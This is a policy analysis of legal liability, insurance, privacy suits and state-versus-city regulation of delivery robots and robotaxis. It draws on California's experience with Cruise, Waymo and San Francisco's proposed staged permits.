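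Video and police records from the scene can also understate an injury. The officer who responded to Perez documented a cut on her arm, but according to the lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. Serve's remark that the man in Chicago walked away with no visible marks is therefore weak evidence that he was unhurt.

### Careless operation or a faulty machine?

The woman can make two kinds of claim. One is negligence, for which she has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured her. Missouri forbids robots to block the public right-of-way, and a breach of that rule would help her. The company could reply that a stop of a few seconds isn't blocking, and that she should have looked. It might add that the robot had working lights, but the law requires lights only at the front and rear, and she came out of a doorway to one side.

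An injured person's own share of the blame affects what she receives, and the rules vary by state. If a jury puts her losses at $40,000 and finds her 60 percent at fault, Missouri reduces the award to $16,000. Illinois would give her nothing, because she is more than half at fault. Someone who trips over a stationary object is found partly at fault more often than someone whom a robot hits from behind.

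The other claim is strict product liability, under which she has to prove that the robot was defective and unreasonably dangerous, but not that anyone was careless. She would need expert witnesses, who would probably argue that a more safely designed robot would have pulled over to the edge before stopping. Strict liability traditionally applies to companies that sell or lease a product, so a company that runs its own robots could argue that it doesn't apply because the company sells deliveries, not robots.

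Perez's complaint names Starship and an unnamed remote operator. It alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or actively steered the robot backward, FOX 10 Phoenix reported. Pleading both makes sense because an injured person can't know which happened. Chicago's two shelter crashes looked alike from the street, but Coco blamed its remote operator's decision and Serve blamed its sensors.

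Arizona requires operators to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. Perez's lawyers can use discovery to ask how many robots that agent was watching at the time. If the number is large, the company's staffing becomes part of the negligence claim, which gives the monitoring duty some force even though it sets no ratio of robots to agents.

### Who pays

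| Where | Minimum insurance for injuries to the public | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, Florida, New Hampshire | $100,000 | All of an operator's robots together |
| Arizona | $100,000, according to the attorney Josh Kolsrud | Each robot |
| Los Angeles permit | $1 million, plus a $1 million umbrella policy | Each incident |

State insurance minimums are low. Missouri requires about $100,000 of coverage for a whole fleet, which is the price of ten Avride robots at the roughly $10,000 each reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single spinal fracture could cost more than that. The company can owe more than the minimum, and a large operator can pay the rest itself. But if a small operator goes bankrupt, an injured person may get little beyond the insurance.

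LADOT also requires each operator to indemnify the city, which means paying claims against it. Suppose the woman falls in Los Angeles instead, where a tree root has narrowed the sidewalk beside the robot, and sues the city too. The operator pays for the city's lawyers and any judgment against the city, even if the city was careless about the root. The only exception is loss caused by the "sole willful misconduct of the City". The indemnity expressly covers claims that a misplaced robot violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, and it isn't capped at the operator's insurance limits.

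This protects taxpayers, but it also gives the city less reason to supervise the robots, since somebody else pays for the mistakes. Cities without a permit system, including every city in Iowa, have no such promise.

Operators in Los Angeles must also post a bond of $100 per robot, or $45,000 for 450 robots. The bond is payable only to the city, so an injured pedestrian can't claim on it.

### What the claims have produced

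The two Chicago bus shelter crashes have been the easiest cases, because nobody disputed who had broken the glass and the repair had a clear price. The city held Serve and Coco responsible for the cost, and the companies arranged the cleanup and new glass directly with JCDecaux, which maintains the shelters. Workers had replaced the glass in both shelters by the morning after the second crash, according to Government Technology.

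Injury cases have moved much more slowly. Anthony Jonas, who may be the Chicago man whose claim Serve processed, told CBS News that he was seeking legal action. Shannon, who had a concussion and a broken collarbone, had not filed suit almost seven months after the crash, according to Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). Avride declined to comment, calling it an active legal matter. Its website said that "collisions with people and obstacles are out of the question".

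Perez is seeking damages for medical expenses, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Arizona generally gives injured people two years to sue, but news of the suit came almost three years after the incident. Unless the lawyers filed earlier than the reports suggest, or an exception applies, Starship could ask the court to dismiss the case as too late, without deciding whether the robot was at fault.

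### Faces, hands and the Illinois privacy law

The largest sums at stake so far are in disputes over data. Oberoi reports in the Chicago Sun-Times article *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two customers filed proposed class actions in Cook County on October 9, 2026. Mitchell Breidinger, a DoorDash customer, is suing Coco. Barry Schain, who received three Uber Eats deliveries from Serve robots, is suing Serve.

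Both complaints rely on Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting biometric identifiers, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. The consulting firm Analysis Group lists the identifiers as fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. Companies must also have a written policy for managing the data, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

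The complaints allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measure customers' faces and hands in three dimensions as they unlock the lid, and scan people the robots pass on the sidewalk. They also allege that Coco shares its data with OpenAI to train AI and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies.

Coco and Serve deny the allegations. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago. Serve says its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate, and that it doesn't use the data to identify individuals. Serve's answer raises the harder legal question of whether the law covers a face measurement that nobody uses to recognize anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a face measurement that cannot identify a person falls outside the law. That helps Serve, but Illinois state courts don't have to follow the ruling, and the plaintiffs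 can argue that a detailed three-dimensional scan could identify someone even if Serve never tries.

The law sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and people don't have to prove any loss. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as one violation, so Schain's three deliveries would probably bring one payment. A class of 10,000 customers could still claim $10 million for negligence alone. Insurance may not cover such claims. Mealey's *Insurer Disputes Coverage For BIPA Suits Over Food Phone Orders* reports that an insurer asked a federal court to rule that a business policy didn't cover two suits under the same law over phone orders for food handled by an AI system.

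If the customers win, the companies can ask for consent in the delivery app, but they have no way to get it from passers-by. A ruling that the law protects people on the sidewalk would therefore force the companies to change what their sensors record or keep, and could do more for pedestrians' privacy than any city permit has.

### Fining a machine with no driver

An Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crosswalk against a stop signal in May 2026 and collided with a truck, the Miami Herald reported. Pennsylvania law treats the robot like a pedestrian. An officer who sees a person cross against the signal can write a ticket, but a robot has nobody with it to take one. Philadelphia has no delivery robot rules of its own. The state transport department can suspend a company's authorization for breaking its terms, or revoke it if the robots can't operate safely. Both are heavy penalties for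 crossing against one signal, so a single violation will probably go unpunished.

Los Angeles has a similar gap, since its rules set no fine for a single badly placed robot. If city workers move a robot from a prohibited place, the operator pays a maintenance laborer's hourly rate plus any storage fees. This recovers the city's costs but hardly punishes a company whose robots cost thousands of dollars each. West Hollywood's penalties for individual breaches are closer to an ordinary traffic fine. Miami-Dade also proposed fines, but the ordinance containing them failed.

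Reports of the crashes in Chicago, Tempe, Jersey City and Philadelphia mention repair bills, lawsuits and changes the companies made themselves, but no fines or suspended permits. Some cities may have quietly fined operators, but small fines do little to reassure residents who never hear of them.

A city or state could ticket robots the way it tickets parked cars, where the ticket goes to the owner no matter who parked. An officer would enter the robot's number, and the citation would go to the operator with a request for the location record. Each fine could be small, but many tickets in a month would give the city a documented reason to reduce the company's fleet. Cities face a similar problem with driverless cars.

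Police and firefighters can physically move a robot that is in their way, though one of Avride's robots weighs about 150 pounds. Stopping a robot that is still driving is harder. Los Angeles requires operators to give the police a 24-hour telephone number, which helps with a badly parked robot but is slow when one is rolling toward a fire hose. Missouri requires a system that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, but doesn't require that anyone on the street be able to use it. Japan's emergency stop button is much better for this, and a state could require one.

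### Would lawsuits be enough?

Some people would leave this to the courts. Kolsrud, the Arizona attorney, says that companies that expect to lose a lot of money over unsafe products "have to fix it. Period." A company that pays for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries in whatever way works best, and the city doesn't have to guess the right speed limit or hire inspectors. Serve took on the cost of the broken bus shelter and changed how its robots behave near shelters, much as this argument predicts.

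It works less well for small harms. Gordon-Washington's only injury was a scratch, and the half day she spent on phone calls was worth more than any court would award for the scratch. She wanted somebody to record the malfunction and insisted that she wasn't seeking a claim, but Avride's representative offered to file a report with the company's insurance carrier.

It is even harder to hold anyone responsible when a robot blocks a path. If a robot fleet makes 1,000 wheelchair users each take a five-minute detour in a year, and their time is valued at $20 an hour, each loses about $1.67 and together they lose about $1,700. Nobody sues over $1.67, and negligence law usually pays nothing for delay without injury. A disability claim about the sidewalk would usually be against the city, which must keep routes accessible, and the operator would bear the cost only if a permit made it promise to.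 For some of those people, the detour means going into the road, which is a greater harm than the lost time.

One solution is to set a fixed sum for the harm, as Illinois' privacy law does for a harm that is hard to value in money. A legislature could do the same for robots that block an accessible route. A few hundred dollars per incident would make complaints worthwhile, and it is far enough below the privacy law's $1,000 that one software error wouldn't bankrupt a small company. Anyone whose way was blocked would still need proof, and the best proof is on the operator's servers.

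Lawsuits are also slow. Perez was injured in 2023, and Starship has had years to change its robots since, so any ruling will probably be about an old version of the software.

A state that preferred lawsuits to permits would still have to require numbers on the robots, an identifiable operator and adequate insurance, since an injured person can't collect damages without them. Missouri already requires the first two but sets a low minimum for insurance. The missing rule would cover evidence. It could require an operator to keep its video for 30 days, and longer once anyone reports an incident and gives the robot's number, the place and the time. The operator would also have to show an injured person the recording of their accident, with other faces blurred, so that they could decide whether to sue before paying a lawyer to find out what happened.

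## What the regulation of self-driving cars shows

Supporters of statewide robot laws often cite self-driving cars, because many states also bar cities from regulating them. California is the best place to see how this has worked. San Francisco has had more driverless traffic than almost any other American city, and its officials objected in writing at nearly every step, so anyone can compare their warnings with what happened.

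### Standards for the car, permission to drive it

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for the vehicle, and the states decide who may drive it. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, writes rules for equipment such as brakes and lights. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel can ask NHTSA for an exemption. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) explains that NHTSA had set no minimum safety standard for driving software. NHTSA makes companies report collisions, but not how many miles their cars drive or how often one blocks a fire engine.

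States license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements, so when software replaced the driver, the states had to decide whether it was fit to drive. Cities kept control of their police and parking rules. Until 2026, police in California could do little when a driverless car committed a moving violation, because an officer normally writes that ticket to the driver.

### California's two regulators

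In 2012, the California legislature gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the job of regulating self-driving cars. In 2014, the DMV allowed companies to test cars with a trained safety driver ready to take the wheel, and its 2018 rules allowed driverless tests and commercial use. A company applying for a permit lists the roads, speeds, hours and weather its cars can handle and certifies that the cars are safe within those limits. The DMV can revoke the permit if the cars operate outside them.

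A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). California cities license taxis, but the CPUC regulates limousines and app-based services such as Uber and Lyft, and it put robotaxis in the same group. If the state had classed them as taxis, San Francisco might have had a say in regulating them. The CPUC allowed trials in 2018 and wrote its rules for paid service in 2020 and 2021.

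Neither the DMV nor the CPUC set a safety level that companies had to meet. According to SFCTA, the CPUC adopted broad goals, such as protecting passengers, but declined to attach targets to them. The DMV collected yearly figures on collisions and miles from companies that were still testing but required no data under a commercial permit, so a company stopped reporting to the DMV just as its service began to grow. San Francisco "does not have a permitting role", according to SFCTA's page on automated vehicles, and could only send comments to the agencies that did.

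### San Francisco's warnings

By 2022 the DMV had allowed two companies, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, to drive throughout San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. That December the city's Board of Supervisors adopted a policy calling for transparent data and local influence over permits. In 2023, city transport staff testified to the DMV in January and July and sent the CPUC written comments in June. In August they briefed the CPUC together with the fire department, which had by then logged dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing its crews.

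On August 10 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour. On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to put the decision on hold, and in September it asked for a rehearing, but neither request stopped the expansion.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, less than eight weeks after the vote, a human driver hit a woman in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Regulators said Cruise had not properly told them about the dragging.

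Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge over a false crash report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of that size, and losing the permits hurt it far more. This suggests that Los Angeles is right to threaten to revoke a delivery robot company's permit for submitting false data, since a fine for hiding an accident may cost the company less than the bad publicity would.

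The crash partly supported San Francisco's position. The city had complained mostly about stalled cars and blocked emergency crews, and dragging a pedestrian was a different kind of failure. Slower growth might have meant fewer Cruise cars on the street that night, but the power to take all of them off the road belonged to a state agency, which used it within 22 days.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

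The next big failure was much closer to what the city had predicted. A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the traffic code requires, but the cars also sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. The workers couldn't keep up, so cars got stuck in intersections and on main roads.

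According to Issues in Science and Technology, Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 of the cars by hand. City dispatchers trying to locate the stalled cars had trouble reaching the company, and one waited on hold for nearly an hour.

Hundreds of these cars stopped and asked for help at once, because they all ran the same software and relied on the same small team. A single car doing so would have looked cautious. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. California had assessed the cars individually and had no rule for a whole fleet needing help in the same hour.

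Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's July 4 celebrations in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo to the city's airport, asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that month that a city supervisor had proposed fining companies whose cars impede emergency crews.

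### What California changed in 2026

California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing some of them in. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the rules. Before applying for a commercial permit, a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe enough).

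The required 50,000 miles are too few to show much about injuries. The national rate for human drivers is about 75 injuries per 100 million miles, or about 0.04 per 50,000 miles. A system ten times as dangerous would still have about a 69 percent chance of driving that distance without injuring anyone. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the safety case. Outside experts can audit a good safety case and test its assumptions, as they do in aviation, but only if the company or the DMV lets them see it.

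Assembly Bill 1777 now lets California police send a company a notice when one of its self-driving cars commits a moving violation (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, June 2026). The DMV's announcement mentions no fine, so a notice probably matters mainly as a record that the DMV can use against the company's permit.

Several rules address complaints that San Francisco's fire department had made for years. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order that closes an area to robotaxis, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This gives cities power over robotaxis, but only during an emergency.

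The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without taking away its whole permit. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV imposed such a limit when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt near the construction site and that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the DMV lets them back on the state's freeways.

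A second law, Senate Bill 1246, deals with the people who operate and support the cars. The June version covered remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argued for the bill on behalf of the state's association of cities, which complained that companies had no duty to send anyone when a car crashed or blocked a road. The bill became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Three days later, Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, described penalties for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, which probably come from the same law.

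An earlier version of the bill was stricter. It required one remote worker for every three cars, a technician on the scene within ten minutes and a California driver's license for remote staff. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized these clauses in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. The version sent to the governor required a US license instead, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

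Reason Foundation mainly objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. That is right on an ordinary day, when a company with 1,000 cars would need 333 people on shift and most of them would be idle. But staffing for ordinary demand failed in the blackout. Instead of meeting a fixed ratio, a company could keep a smaller team and show that it can call in many more people within minutes, or it could program its cars to need less help when traffic signals go dark.

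The DMV's rules also allow heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union sued over that part in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change, as the law firm Covington (2026) noted. Companies still need permits from both agencies but not from any city.

### San Francisco's proposal for staged permits

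SFCTA's board voted 9–0 on September 30, 2025, to approve a different kind of permit. A company would start small and earn each expansion by meeting published limits on crashes, stalled cars and blocked emergency crews. A company that missed them could be moved back a stage.

| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Miles needed first | Blocked emergency crews allowed per million miles |
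|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 100 | Almost anywhere, any time | None | 0 |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | Evenings, mainly quiet residential areas | 2 million with a safety driver | 70 |
| Paid service, first step | 100 | Evenings, mainly quiet residential areas | 1 million driverless | 30 |
| Paid service, second step | 500 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core | 2 million driverless | 4 |
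| Paid service, third step | 1,000 | Almost anywhere, any time | 5 million driverless | 2 |

San Francisco has roughly 830,000 residents, so a company would start its driverless pilot with about 165 cars and could eventually run about 3,300. Uber and Lyft together had up to 6,000 cars on the city's streets at a time in 2016. These limits are generous, which suggests that San Francisco wanted to slow the spread of robotaxis rather than keep them out.

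Setting the crash limits is harder. SFCTA used the national average for human drivers as a placeholder and warned that a real permit would need local figures. With a limit of 75 injuries per 100 million miles, a company that injured one person in its first million driverless miles would already be over the limit, even if another driver had caused the crash. SFCTA therefore leaves the response to the regulator, who would have to explain it in writing. That is sensible, but it means the limits have little influence on decisions in the early stages, when the public is most nervous.

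The limits on stalled cars are more useful because stalls are common. Stalls during the blackout would have far exceeded them. At the last stage, a company is allowed two stalled cars per million miles that have to be retrieved in person, so the 64 retrievals on December 20 would have used up the allowance for 32 million miles. If an average trip is five miles, that is about 16 months of paid driving at San Francisco's December 2024 volume.

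The staged permit wouldn't have prevented the blackout failure, though. Waymo might have passed every stage under ordinary conditions and still stalled the first time all its cars needed help at once. A regulator would have to test for that separately, for example by simulating a power cut and measuring how long the company takes to respond to every car.

SFCTA can't issue these permits, and the state has not adopted the proposal. The DMV's new power to cap fleets resembles part of the proposal, but the agency's announcement includes no limits on crashes or stalls that a company must meet before it expands its fleet.

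### San Diego's vote and the bills in Congress

Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would come to San Diego. In January 2026, the board of the local transit agency voted almost unanimously to oppose any expansion without local oversight (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026). On September 14, the city council unanimously passed a resolution, which changes no law, urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). San Diego officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

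The head of the Los Angeles transport department had already taken a position similar to San Diego's. In *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rubio-Cornejo (2025) asked the Los Angeles city council to support state and federal bills that favor local control.

KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reports that San Diego's council wanted protection for workers whose jobs automated vehicles may affect, as well as safety, and that the resolution's sponsors spoke up for taxi, rideshare and delivery drivers. A council has every right to care about jobs, but a company could fairly suspect that a city with the power to make the safety decision would turn it down however safe its cars were. This is the best argument for keeping that decision with the state.

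Congress could take power away from both states and cities. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred them from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. The Senate never passed it, but there have been later attempts. California was still adding rules in September 2026, so it clearly believed it had the power to. If a similar bill became law, companies would probably argue that the DMV's safety-case requirement is a rule about performance, and the state would reply that it only decides who may drive. In mid-2026 *Product Safety, Investigations, and Recalls*, on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, told companies to expect more chances to influence vehicle-safety policy, including through Congress.

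The federal bill that San Diego's resolution supports, H.R. 10033, has the narrower aim of setting federal rules for how companies work with emergency crews. It is probably the bill that Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced in July. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes that bill as a response to Waymo cars that delayed responders and drove through construction zones.

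### Did leaving cities out work?

The case for state control is that a useful service grew quickly and seems to be safe. Robotaxi trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, and Waymo now operates in 15 US cities. The service would probably have grown much more slowly if each of the smaller cities around San Francisco Bay had written its own permits, because a taxi is much less useful if it can't cross city lines.

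The safety evidence is good, but Waymo produced most of it. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85 percent figure could plausibly be as low as 39 percent. An earlier study of 25.3 million miles, which Waymo employees co-wrote with the insurer Swiss Re, found 92 percent fewer injury claims.

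Outsiders can check the number of crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's published reports show 681 collisions involving automated vehicles in San Francisco between July 2021 and May 2025, but that count covers several companies and includes minor bumps. SFCTA complained in 2025 that the public couldn't get mileage by operator for a given place, and that Waymo had stopped disclosing its local trip numbers. The CPUC began requiring more detailed reports that year, but the companies asked it to keep much of the content confidential, and some confidentiality claims had been "under review" for more than three years. The DMV's new rules require companies to report miles. If the DMV publishes them, independent researchers will be able to calculate the crash rates.

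If Waymo's figures are roughly right, delaying the rollout of robotaxis would lead to more injuries. If robotaxis injure people four-fifths less often than human drivers do, they would injure about 1.5 people over 10 million miles, compared with about 7.5 for human drivers at the national rate. A permit that delayed those miles would therefore allow about six more injuries. San Francisco's proposal doesn't count injuries caused by delay.

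The case against state control is that it shut out the people who saw the problems first. The record supports this for stalled cars and blocked emergency crews. The fire department warned the CPUC in August 2023, but the 30-second line and the two-minute order did not come until April 2026, after a blackout that left a dispatcher on hold. The case is weaker for crashes, where the city had no special knowledge and the DMV acted against Cruise fairly quickly.

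The freeway ban supports the same conclusion. Freeways are the state's own roads, and its highway patrol could see what Waymo's cars did there. On city streets, the firefighters and dispatchers work for the city, and SFCTA notes that regulators didn't collect reports of cars blocking emergency crews. California could have fixed much of this without giving San Francisco a veto, by counting the city's reports and letting them affect the next permit.

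### What carries over to sidewalks

Delivery robots can fail together, as robotaxis did, and Coco's robots have already clustered on a Chicago sidewalk after a single error. The number of supervisors matters most when this happens. If 500 robots stopped at once and 20 supervisors each took three minutes to restart one, the last robot would wait 75 minutes. At Japan's ratio of four robots per operator, it would wait 12 minutes. A city could ask a company to run a drill for such a failure before raising its fleet cap, and could require robots that lose contact to wait at the edge of the sidewalk, away from curb ramps.

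The emergency rules for self-driving cars would work for robots with small changes. A robot company can answer the phone in 30 seconds as easily as a car company can, and it can receive an electronic order to keep its robots out of an area. But a robot moving at 5 miles per hour covers only about 880 feet in two minutes, a little more than one long Chicago block. Robots already inside the area should probably stop clear of doors and hydrants and wait.

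Staged permits suit delivery robots well, and Washington, DC, already uses a simple version. But a city can't base the stages on injuries, because the robots drive too few miles. Coco and Serve together drove fewer than 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, less than the DMV requires of one car company in a single phase of testing. Stalls are easier to measure. If the robots had stopped for more than two minutes once every 200 miles, the limit San Francisco proposed for its driverless pilot, there would have been about 150 such stops in Chicago in 2025. That is enough for a city to estimate the rate to within about 16 percent and tell whether a company was improving from one year to the next.

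Cities should design their reporting rules for robots to avoid the problems California had with self-driving cars. A permit should require the full recording of any serious accident, so that a company can't describe the impact and leave out what its machine did next. It should require the company to keep reporting miles and incidents after the trial ends. It should also specify which figures the city will publish, because the CPUC left that open and companies claimed confidentiality.

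Police notices would also work for robots. They would record violations, such as the Avride robot's crossing against a signal in Philadelphia, and a regulator that can suspend an operator could act on that record.

### Where sidewalks are different

Self-driving cars are so much heavier and faster than delivery robots that a state can reasonably require millions of miles of testing before it allows the cars into a city center. The same requirement would keep robot companies out of business to prevent a much smaller danger. The usual harm from a sidewalk robot is a blocked path, which a test track wouldn't reveal.

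The argument for one statewide rule is also weaker for delivery robots. A robotaxi may cross several cities in an hour and would be of little use if each city could refuse it entry. Delivery robots make short trips, so a closed zone or a lower speed limit in one city changes a few routes there and does not affect service in neighboring cities.

Local knowledge is also more useful for regulating sidewalk robots than for regulating self-driving cars. San Francisco's officials were experts on fire calls and congestion, but they had no particular insight into how a car's software tracks pedestrians. Whether a robot blocks a path depends mostly on the sidewalk, which city staff look after.

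Sidewalk robots also have no federal regulator to back up the state. After the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars under NHTSA's supervision to fix the software that had made one of them pull over. NHTSA doesn't count sidewalk robots as motor vehicles, so there is no equivalent recall process for them, even after a failure like the Chicago bus shelter crashes. This might change for models that also use the road, such as Coco's newest, because a machine that spends most of its day in traffic would be harder to describe as a sidewalk robot.

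California gave decisions about robotaxis to two state agencies instead of cities, and one of them, the DMV, was able to shut down Cruise in three weeks. Florida's transport department had still written no rules for delivery robots in February 2026, though cities and counties there can regulate safety. If a state took that power away from cities and counties without giving an agency the staff and authority to use it, nobody could shut down a company as the DMV did.
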